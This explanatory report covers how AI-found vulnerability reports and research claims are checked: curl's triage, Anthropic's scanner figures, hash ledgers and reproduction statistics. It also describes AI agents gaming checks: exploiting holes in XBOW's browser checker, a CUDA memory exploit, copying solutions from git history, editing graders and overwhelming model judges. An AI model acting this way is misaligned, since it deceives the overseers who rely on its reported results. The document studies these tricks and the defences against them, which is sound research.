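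Since 26 October, curl has asked reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub and to keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. In recent years, the maintainers could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high severity, so most reports now fall under the public procedure. Attackers can also read these reports, which gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Someone might post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a problem.

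curl can't simply ignore the minor flaws. The CVE system has an appeals process, so if the project refuses a number for a real vulnerability, another organisation can assign one. For the public issues, the maintainers use a label for reports awaiting assessment and others for no vulnerability, low severity and medium severity. Stenberg invites anybody who disagrees with a verdict to argue against it.

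### Elastic's agent for incoming reports

Elastic received over 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. A senior engineer there needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. At that rate, reading them all would take 695 to 1,390 hours, which could be more than one person's full-time work for the six months. The company therefore built an agent to assess reports first and to reproduce the claim where that seems worthwhile.

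HackerOne's AI filters the reports first. Elastic's agent then reads each remaining report on a temporary machine that doesn't run any code. It works out what the reporter claims, whether the behaviour is intended, who could exploit it, whether the affected version is still supported, how severe the flaw would be and whether an automatic test is possible. A second review assesses the report before taking the first analysis into account, and if the two fundamentally disagree, the case goes to a person.

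For a report worth testing, the system starts a second machine with a fresh copy of the relevant Elastic products. It follows the reporter's steps from a container without internet access, and a model interprets the output. Both machines shut down within 30 minutes. This isolation is necessary because the steps come from a stranger and may be an attack on Elastic.

Reproduction confirms about half of the claims it tests. Many of the others fail because the reporter used a version that lacks a later patch. In some cases the steps work but produce behaviour that Elastic expects under the reporter's settings. The agent can recognise this only because Elastic has given it rules about what each product should do.

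The agent rejects roughly 70% of reports from reading alone, so Elastic saves money by having it judge reports before running their evidence. But the agent may reject a true report before anyone has tried it. When Elastic compared the agent's judgements with its own past decisions, the agent was too sceptical about cross-site scripting, a flaw that XBOW can confirm with a browser.

Elastic tuned the agent's rules on 300 old reports whose outcomes it knew. Over five rounds, precision rose from 52% to 68%, which means that Elastic's staff had rejected about a third of the reports that the tuned agent would have accepted. Elastic measured this on the same reports it used to write the rules, so performance on new ones could be worse. A typical report costs about $2. A person still makes the final decision on every report.

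### The 45 findings of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, curl received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They came from OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models search open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. The scanner rated one finding medium and 44 low. Each had its own report and a reproducer, or proof of concept, and many had a suggested patch. The email also contained 23 findings that the scanner itself classed as ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the results for the other 45:

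| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Plain bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings about curl, 41 were defects, a precision of 91%, and five were vulnerabilities, a precision of 11%. The scanner had claimed vulnerabilities, so 11% is the fair measure of its claims. But what a reproducer can establish is closer to the existence of a defect, so a check that required only a working reproducer would probably have passed almost all of the findings.

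The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced curl's correct behaviour with a method that introduced the vulnerability the finding described. A script can show which of two methods a program uses, but not which one is safe.

A much larger share of the batch than usual pointed to real defects. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl described plain bugs. Another 15–16% were vulnerabilities in April, so a little under 60% of ordinary reports pointed to a real defect. For the scanner's findings, the figure was 91%, but a smaller share were vulnerabilities than among ordinary reports. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

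The 11% also depends on how curl defines a vulnerability. The project had been raising its requirements for low severity, and it now treats far-fetched problems as plain bugs more often. Overworked maintainers have a reason to do this, since a plain bug needs no CVE or advisory. If a third of the 36 plain bugs had counted as vulnerabilities under the older standard, the figure would have been 38%, still far below 91%, so the stricter standard probably explains only part of the difference. Anyone who thinks the maintainers are too strict can read the issues and object.

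curl has also had decades of testing and several earlier AI scans, which have removed many of the easier flaws. The same scanner might find a higher proportion of vulnerabilities in a project that has had less attention.

The plain bugs had some value, and the maintainers began fixing them. Eleven of the reported problems were still open on 18 November. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. As far as Stenberg could tell, the findings were mostly theoretical problems that no user had run into. The project had joined the service willingly, but Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial.

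### Five confirmed findings that became one

A smaller case in May 2026 had gone much the same way. In April, Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to its model Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Somebody with access scanned curl and sent the project a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, at low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions.

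According to the scan's notes, "confirmed" meant that several agents had read the code and the main session had then checked each candidate by reading the source again. The model had confirmed its own findings, so the word had little value. Two of the five were real defects, compared with 41 of 45 in November, when every finding had a reproducer.

This fits the idea that reproducers remove false claims about behaviour but don't correct the label. Five findings are too few to prove it, though, and the two scans differed in other ways. The May report also listed about twenty problems that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none of those were false positives. The model could evidently find defects reliably, and its mistakes were mostly about security.

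Other companies' tools produce similar lists. A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in collaboration with OpenAI and found 22 issues of varying severity. When Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

### What Anthropic's dashboard counts

Anthropic scans open-source software itself and keeps a public count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026, three days before the curl email:

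| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models, including Mythos Preview | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six outside firms review the findings. They reproduce each one, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. They accepted 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a precision that Anthropic calls the "true positive rate".

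The rate includes some findings that are of no use to a maintainer. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding counts as a true positive even if someone had already reported the bug or the maintainer will not fix it. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug that is outside the threats the project defends against or in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic counts this way because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers have seen the report. It warns that the firms can be wrong and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure of impact.

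Under this definition, a firm could have counted most of curl's 36 plain bugs as true positives. The 94.2% is therefore comparable to the 91% of curl findings that were real defects. The dashboard has no figure comparable to the 11% that the maintainers considered vulnerabilities. The two results don't contradict each other, but a reader who takes "true positive" to mean a vulnerability worth fixing will expect far too many of them.

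We also can't assume that the 94.2% holds for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms have reviewed only 17% of them and Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity. The rate among the rest could be higher or lower. For example, severe memory errors may be easier to confirm than subtle minor ones, but dramatic claims may be more likely to be exaggerated. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining candidates would settle the question.

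The rate doesn't cover most of the reports maintainers received, either. Of the 5,087 reports, 63% had no outside review, in part because some maintainers ask for findings straight from the model. According to the dashboard, these unreviewed reports may contain false positives. The curl maintainers received their batch this way. Maintainers who sign up get findings sooner but have to do the work the firms would have done.

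Outside review is slow, and Anthropic says it is the step that limits the whole process. The firms had judged 4,147 more findings valid than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of those will have been duplicates or bugs that the projects had already fixed, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it lacks the capacity to report.

The rate has risen by more than new reviews alone can explain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the counts for 26 August as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid, which is 91.4%. Over the next ten weeks, the number reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. At least 65 older findings must have moved from invalid to valid, or some invalid ones must have dropped out of the count.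 Anthropic lists changes to three other totals, from which it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, but it doesn't mention a change to this one.

### VulnCheck's review of the record

The most persistent outside critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. Garrity compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026). The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate, so Garrity doubted the true positive rate, which was then 91.4%.

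Anthropic's definitions weaken that argument. Duplicates are real bugs, so they are true positives under Anthropic's definition. An entry can also be marked withdrawn because somebody edited its text and created a new entry. But Anthropic gives findings it has retracted the same status, and outsiders can't tell why most withdrawn entries were withdrawn.

Garrity also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger only 202 fixed ones. The gap remained in November, when the figures were 629 and 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the lower figure, as did its headline coverage in the trade press. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked both sources and found that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The higher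 figure is therefore the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the findings reported. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, where experts supplied tested fixes, maintainers had repaired more than half.

Garrity also observed that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. This supports the maintainers' view, because a finding can be true, reproducible and severe but worth nothing to maintainers who have already fixed the problem.

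### Why severity ratings come out too high

Garrity compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, and the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

Anthropic had already published a similar result in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. Reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated critical or high severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid but only 1,094 (62.4%) critical or high. They therefore rated 31% of the valid findings less severe than the model had estimated.

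As of May, Claude Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates (27%) critical or high. Among findings that maintainers have rated, the share is nine out of ten, because Anthropic reports the severe ones first.

That selection would produce a gap even if Claude were unbiased on average. If two careful people rate a thousand flaws, each will rate some too high and some too low. Among the flaws that the first person rated high, many will be ones that this person overrated. The second person will rate those lower, although neither is biased. Part of Garrity's 40-point gap probably arises this way.

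Another selection effect works in the opposite direction. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and maintainers rarely publish advisories for plain bugs. Findings like the 36 in curl would therefore be missing from the comparison, even though the model overrated them the most. With both effects present, nobody can use the two percentages to correct Claude's ratings. To do that, a second person would have to rate a sample of findings from every severity level without seeing the model's ratings.

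Garrity (2026) also pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger gives only the final ratings, not the underlying scores for factors such as how much access an attacker needs. Without those scores, it is hard to see where Claude and the maintainers disagree. Claude might be misjudging the code, or it might be assuming an attacker whom the maintainers consider unrealistic.

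A high rating can also influence the people and models that check it. Elastic found that in over 30% of analyses, early versions of its agent adopted the reporter's language without verifying it. Its second reviewer therefore calculates a severity score before looking at the first score.

### How hashes let outsiders check the record

Anthropic can't publish the details of a flaw before there is a patch, because attackers would use them. Until it publishes them, the public can't check its totals. Schneier (2026) objected to this in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, describing the company's position as "trust us". The ledger is a partial answer to this objection, since it lets Anthropic commit to a finding without revealing it.

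The method uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short code. Changing a single character produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to write a second document with the same code.

For each finding, Anthropic creates a file in a fixed format. It includes the project, the version and location of the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings so far and a hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic hashes the whole file with a standard function, SHA-3-512, and publishes the result in the ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file, and anyone can then hash it and compare the result with the one in the ledger.

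If the hashes match, Anthropic has not changed the file since it published the hash. It can't quietly lower a severity rating after a maintainer disagrees, or add a better proof of concept and present it as the original. This makes Garrity's severity comparison more trustworthy, because an outsider can check Claude's original rating for any finding whose file is public.

A matching hash doesn't show that the finding is true. A file about an invented flaw can have a matching hash too, so somebody still has to run the reproduction steps. The ledger also had only 7,349 entries in November, fewer than a fifth of the candidates. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps the hash and the date but never shows the file, so outsiders can count the withdrawals but can't examine the mistakes.

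The dates are less reliable than the contents. They come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash. According to Garrity, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, both times in bulk. Someone who wants proof that a finding existed on a certain day needs a copy of the ledger saved on or before that day.

From 2027, outsiders will be able to check many of the files sooner. For flaws reported from 1 January, Anthropic is shortening its disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for critical and high severity, and to 45 for the rest. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, so they may not stay secret for 90 days. The new periods don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS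 Scanner. Maintainers will have less time for reviewed findings, although Anthropic will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update.

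## Can the agent fool the check?

An agent can find a way to pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because if it keeps trying things until the check accepts one, it will use whichever method passes first, even if that method skips the work.

Cheating is often easier than making the discovery. Few targets contain the kind of flaw the agent is looking for, but a mistake in the checker is there on every target. Suppose an agent finds a real flaw in a share p of its attempts and a hole in the checker in a share h. Then

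precision = p / (p + h)

If 1% of runs produce a real finding and 4% produce a false one that passes the check, only one in five accepted findings is real, and running the agent more times doesn't change that proportion. Dolan-Gavitt told the Black Hat audience that "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" A 0day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

### Three ways past XBOW's browser check

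Dolan-Gavitt described three mistakes in XBOW's cross-site scripting checker, which watches a browser for an agreed message from the target's site. Each mistake let agents pass the check without finding a real flaw.

XBOW forgot to check what type of address the agent had submitted. Most web addresses start with "https:", but if an address starts with "javascript:", the browser runs the rest as code. An agent submitted one that displayed the message, so the code came from the address and not from the target's site.

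XBOW had also switched off the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one site's pages from interfering with another's. An agent found that it could now "rewrite history", which probably means that it used the browser's history functions to make its own page appear under the target's address. The checker relied on the address to tell whose page had produced the message, but without the policy the address was no longer trustworthy.

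The last mistake came from an attempt to catch more real flaws. Some sites have firewalls that block the usual test message, so XBOW also accepted a message in the browser's console, a log for developers. But pages normally write to the console too, sometimes including text that a visitor has typed, so a message there doesn't prove that an attacker's script ran.

All three holes are easy to close, but closing the last one makes real flaws behind those firewalls harder to confirm again.

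### Why a canary is harder to fake

In each case the agent knew what the checker was looking for and only had to produce it. With a canary, the agent doesn't know the string until it reaches the place where the tester hid it, so it can't fake it beforehand. In the formula, h falls to the negligible chance of a lucky guess plus the chance that the agent reaches the string by a route the tester overlooked.

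XBOW's agents collected canaries by an overlooked route, logging in with default passwords. An agent that can run commands on the target's server doesn't need a password, because it can open the file containing the canary. A canary therefore works only if the agent starts outside the target, but many teams give their agents inside access because the agents find more flaws that way.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

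The best-known research case came from the company Sakana AI in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) to replace operations in the machine learning library PyTorch. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) covers the announcement and the correction that followed within days. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups, and Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user noticed the problem by examining some of the kernels.

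The tasks came from KernelBench, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a fault of this kind in the benchmark. The evaluation runs a trusted version of the operation and the new kernel, then compares their answers. If it reads the kernel's answer from the memory that the trusted version used, it finds the correct answer there even when the kernel has done nothing. Such a kernel is also extremely fast, and anyone who reran it with the same evaluation code would have got the same speedup.

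Sakana later built a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Some of the cheating kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster.

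The original kernels are still awkward to use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a new system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to check for cheating in the kernels listed as correct, starting with the fastest, until they found an acceptable one.

Physics offers a cheap extra test. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in the standard way takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question. The multiplication therefore takes at least

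137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.138 milliseconds

and a kernel that reports a shorter time hasn't done the work. This exposes absurd speedups but not a fake improvement of 20% on a slow program.

### Passing without doing the work in 2026

The largest set of recent cases comes from Scale AI, a company that builds AI benchmarks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passing attempts. They counted a violation only if the log showed that the agent had a way around the test, deliberately chose to use it, and affected or intended to affect the grade. The most common method was to look up the reference solution in the project's git history, the record of all changes to its code.

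On SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed dramatically between models:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it, which removes the task from the comparison, but this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. Uncorrected differences between the test set-ups, such as internet access, may also have given the newest models fewer chances to cheat. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that cheating must increase as models improve.

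Research agents take similar shortcuts. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed figures from published papers and asked agents to recreate them. One figure showed whether improvements found by an evolutionary search carry over to other models. The agent skipped the search and typed in an "improved" design. Falck and colleagues picked their examples from the tasks where their own system beat the others by the most, so the examples don't show how common such shortcuts are.

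Agents don't always try to fool the check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the researchers read the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. Seven of 11 collaborators had expected cherry-picking.

### A separate checker and a clean machine

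The obvious defence is a checker that the agent did not write and can't overrule. By itself, it can make matters worse. In Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, researchers from Berkeley had Claude Opus 4.6 search web applications for cross-site scripting, with access to the source code and a command line. They ran it on 27 applications and added one defence at a time:

| Check | Accepted | Real | Precision |
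|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own findings | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A separate browser check detects the script | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The check also uses a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The proof may also use only an attacker's and a visitor's normal actions | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Attacker and victim also have separate accounts with the right permissions | 14 | 14 | 100% |

When the agent judged its own results, it often saw its test text in a page, assumed the script had run, and stopped. The browser check prevented this mistake, but the agent then kept trying until the browser signaled that the script had run. It often got that signal by writing the script directly into the application's database or files.

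RECEIPT prevents this by discarding everything the agent changed and replaying only the submitted proof on a clean machine. The agent could still put the script directly into the browser doing the checking. RECEIPT therefore limits the victim's side of the proof to ordinary actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, and runs the attacker's side on a machine that can only send web requests. It also creates a random token for every replay, which the script on the victim's page has to return. The token ties the signal to one particular attempt, but unlike a canary it doesn't prove access to anything secret, because the attacker's script receives it.

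The last defence is for attacks that really happen but don't exploit a vulnerability, such as an administrator adding a script to a site that lets administrators add scripts. RECEIPT takes the roles from each project's security documentation and changes the passwords of more privileged accounts before the replay. The checker in effect uses the maintainers' view of what counts as an attack.

The number of real findings rose from 5 to 14 as the check became stricter, probably because an agent that can't cheat has to keep looking. In a larger test on 50 applications, all 30 accepted findings were real, though a sample that small is still compatible with a true precision of about 90%.

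Most of the effort is preparation. Somebody has to write scripts that build each application, create its accounts and define the roles, and the system needs a second copy of the application for checking. RECEIPT also misses many flaws. In 45 tests on software with a known flaw, it found that flaw in 16 and a different real flaw in another six. False findings would get through if the roles were defined incorrectly or if the "clean" copy contained something that real installations don't.

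A clean machine also doesn't help if the answer is already on it. In the tasks that Luo and colleagues studied, every fresh copy could contain the git history with the solution. They found that blocking the route an agent had used was not enough, because the information could still be available by another. They now replay the old cheat against the repaired task, then let new agents attempt the task and review every attempt that passes. After the final repairs in three case studies, no agent reached the protected information, but three cases are a small test.

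### Hidden inputs

If an agent knows the test data, it can write a program that works only on those data. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes agents that repeatedly improved a program's score on a quick test without improving it on tasks they could not see. Testing on hidden inputs exposes this. Sakana's newer benchmark varies the inputs and starting states, and KernelBench can now draw its random numbers from several distributions.

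Hidden inputs take work to produce, and they have to stay hidden. Each pass or fail result the agent sees reveals a little about them, so a team that allows unlimited attempts needs new inputs.

They don't prevent the memory fault in the CUDA case. The evaluation calculates the correct answer for each input, so a kernel that picks up this answer will be right every time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar case in which OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast kernel, wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scoring system had already calculated. The defence is to keep the answer where the agent's code can't reach it, for example by calculating it in a separate process after the agent's code has finished.

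### Testing on the flawed and the repaired version

For a known vulnerability, a checker can run the proof of concept on the software before and after the repair. *CyberFactory* (2026) gives the formal rule that the benchmark CyberGym uses:

V(x) = 1[CRASH(b⁻, x)] ∧ 1[¬CRASH(b⁺, x)]

Here x is the input, b⁻ is the version before the patch and b⁺ is the version after it. The input passes only if it crashes b⁻ and doesn't crash b⁺. This check rejects scripts that would crash any version, like the OpenSSL script in Chen's study, and scripts that report success whatever happens.

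Passing the test doesn't show which flaw caused the crash. *CyberBinGym* (2026) points out that the test checks only how the program exits, so a pass can encourage an agent to believe a wrong explanation. The risk is greater when the repaired version is the next release, which may contain dozens of other fixes.

Of the 30 cases that Chen tested on both versions, ten passed, but only two of those also passed every further check. In five of the ten, the signal didn't match the behaviour of the flaw. Two others gave the same signal when Chen replaced the attack with harmless input, and in one the harmless test made no sense for that kind of flaw. One of the two that passed everything was a cross-site scripting flaw in the web framework Beego, where the old version returned the attacker's text unchanged and the new one made it harmless. A run with harmless input takes little effort and would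 be a sensible addition to any two-version test.

The test can also reject true findings. Some of the crashes that Desai and colleagues found in patched software may have come from an incomplete patch or from a different flaw that the agent had discovered. The repaired version may also be hard to obtain. Chen could not build it in three cases, and in some others the software archive no longer supplied the fix, so a signal that persisted there may be due to the missing fix rather than to a fault in the script.

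A new flaw has no official patch, so somebody has to write one. If the agent writes both the proof and the patch, it can pass the check by disabling the whole feature, which stops any crash in it. Cloudflare has a person review the patch, which helps but takes an engineer's time.

### Reading the full log

The other defences test the result. Reading the log of everything the agent did can reveal how it produced that result, including whether it looked at the git history or changed the scoring code. Reading the log can also catch cheats that nobody had thought to block.

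Cheating is hard to spot in an agent's log because the log is so long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this that researchers at Meta built from 169 logs of research agents that had cheated. The median log had more than a million characters, which would take a person around 12 hours to read. It contained 264 commands, of which typically just one was a cheat. In one example, the agent edited the grading program to keep the best result instead of the average.

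Li and colleagues asked language models to identify the cheating commands in agents' logs. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100. Finding the exact command is harder than detecting that a log contains cheating, so a gate that only has to flag the log might do better. But every log in the test contained a cheat, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would flag a log without one.

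In 128 of the logs, the researchers used a model to insert the cheat, because agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. A plain instruction is therefore worth including, but checking is still necessary, because the agents in *MLR-Bench* invented results despite being told not to.

Luo and colleagues have one model read the log, a second argue against its verdict, and a third settle disagreements. In a test on 39 logs, two of the researchers agreed on the exact category for 31, and the models chose the same category as the researchers for all 31. Those are presumably the clearer cases, and a team would most want a reliable judge for the other eight.

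### Repairing a program and persuading a reviewer

Advocates of mechanical checks can argue that these checks at least fail in consistent, visible ways. XBOW's checker always accepted "javascript:" addresses until someone added a rule against them, after which it rejected them. But an agent that finds such a hole can use it on every target.

A check may also have many flaws that an agent can exploit. KernelBench's developers report that new exploits appear after they patch the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. They still recommend that people inspect any high-scoring result.

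An agent can persuade a model reviewer to accept a wrong answer. The benchmark *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that trained against a checker which relied partly on a language model. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the model until it accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style, but other things might also sway a model, and nobody can list them all the way a programmer can list the address types a browser accepts.

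Falck and colleagues argue that a judge that examines the whole run afterwards is harder to fool than a check written in advance, because the judge is a moving target. They also hide the judge's scoring guide from the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025) offers some support, since a model judge was very good at spotting clear cheating on programming tasks and hidden tests added little. Falck's judge agreed only weakly with human experts, at 0.19 on a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relationship. But the experts agreed with each other at only 0.30, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed.

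Models may be more useful for attacking a checker than for replacing it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that leading models could pass 323 of 1,968 benchmark tasks, or 16%, without solving them or seeing the checking code. In its remedy, one agent looks for ways to cheat, another repairs the checker, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes. Luo and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of attacks on KernelBench from 62% to zero. The third agent is essential because a repair could otherwise stop cheating by rejecting honest solutions too.

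## What does a failed reproduction show?

A failed reproduction may mean that the claim is false, but true claims can fail for other reasons. The reproducer, meaning the agent, program or person making the attempt, may not be capable enough, or may lack something it needs, such as a dataset or a password. It may also be impossible to rebuild the environment in which the claim holds. A check that rejects every claim that fails to reproduce will therefore reject some true ones, and the people who run it won't learn which.

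### True vulnerabilities that fail the test

Some flaws depend on timing. Microsoft describes one that its engineers found with MDASH in the Windows code that receives network packets. The code gives up its hold on a block of memory and then uses the block again, which does harm only if another part of Windows releases the memory between the two steps. Three other parts can do so, but an attacker has to keep sending packets until one of them does it at the right moment. If one packet in 10,000 succeeds, a test that sends 1,000 packets has only about a 10% chance of triggering the flaw, while a test that sends 30,000 has a 95% chance. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, but a tester who gave up early could easily have called it a false alarm.

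Other flaws need a particular configuration. Two packets trigger the double release in the Windows service for encrypted connections, but only if an administrator has set up the machine to accept such connections, for example as a VPN server. A tester who starts the service on an ordinary Windows machine and sends the same two packets won't reproduce the flaw, because that machine isn't vulnerable.

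Special hardware and outside services cause similar problems. A flaw in a device's firmware may appear only on the device itself, because an emulator doesn't behave exactly like the real chip. If an application lets people log in through another company, a fresh copy has no account with that company. Elastic's test container has no internet access, so it probably couldn't test a flaw in that kind of login.

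### True research results that nobody can repeat

When something needed to reproduce research is missing, it is often the data. ReAgent's developers could not audit some projects, mostly because data or trained models were missing, and *FABSCORE* left more than a quarter of its claims undecided because the code or evidence was missing or incomplete. Some data never become public because they are commercially valuable or contain private information.

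Random seeds are also often missing. Only nine of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* came with seeds or execution traces, although 20 came with code. These figures are among the survey's more reliable ones, because its coders agreed more often about what developers had released than about questions like how autonomous a system was.

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 84% and a rerun with a new seed gives 81%. Without the original seed, nobody can tell whether the 84% was luck, a mistake or made up. One remedy is to run the experiment with 20 new seeds, which takes 20 times as much computing as a single rerun. If the results range from 79% to 85%, the published figure is plausible but near the top of the range. If none exceeds 82%, the paper and the code probably differ in something besides the seed.

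Cost is a bigger obstacle to reproducing claims in machine learning than in security, because a security agent's expensive search can produce a result that is inexpensive to check. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, one run of an automated system cost $1.2 million and produced validated flaws and patches for 948 ways an ordinary user of a Linux machine could gain greater control of it. A maintainer who doubts one of them can run a single exploit without repeating the search. But if a laboratory claims that $1.2 million of training produced a better model, a sceptic may have to spend a similar sum to check.

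### The chance that a failed claim is true

Three numbers determine how much a failure reveals: the share p of candidates that are true, the share s of true candidates that the reproducer confirms, and the share f of false candidates that pass anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 30% of candidates are true, the reproducer succeeds on 80% of the true ones, and 1% of the false ones pass, then

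P(true | failed) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.99) = 0.06 / 0.753 ≈ 8%

With a success rate of only 40%, the result is 0.18 / 0.873, or about 21%. For 1,000 candidates, the two cases look like this:

| | 80% success | 40% success |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 240 | 120 |
| True claims that fail | 60 | 180 |
| False claims that pass | 7 | 7 |
| False claims that fail | 693 | 693 |
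| Chance that a failed claim is true | 8% | 21% |
| Share of true findings lost | 20% | 60% |
| Precision of what passes | 97% | 94% |

The weaker reproducer loses three times as many true findings, but precision hardly changes. A team that measures only the precision of its reports would not notice the difference.

The result also depends heavily on what share of candidates are true. In the *HydroMind* experiment, about 70% of the agent's research claims held up even in the weakest set-up. If 70% of candidates are true and the reproducer succeeds on 40% of the true ones, a claim that fails still has a 59% chance of being true, so calling it refuted would probably be wrong.

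A team can learn more from a failure by recording whether the test ran. Suppose the 40% reproducer is really an 80% reproducer that can't get half of its tests to start, for reasons unrelated to whether the claims are true. A claim whose test never started still has a 30% chance of being true, while one whose test ran and failed has an 8% chance. The 21% is an average of these two groups.

Trying again helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. If each attempt reproduces 40% of true claims, two independent attempts would miss 36% of them, while a single attempt would miss 60%. But if the test needs a device that the team doesn't own, the second attempt will fail too. Every extra attempt also increases the chance that a false claim passes.

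### How stricter evidence loses true flaws

How often reproductions succeed depends partly on how strict the designer makes the check. In Dolan-Gavitt's file-reading example, the loose test requires the server's password file, and the strict one requires a script that can return any file.

Dolan-Gavitt gave no error rates for the two tests, so the following ones are invented. Of 1,000 candidates, 300 are true. The loose test passes 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, while the strict test passes 70% and 1%:

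| | True findings reported | False findings reported | True findings lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 285 | 70 | 15 | 80% |
| Strict test | 210 | 7 | 90 | 97% |

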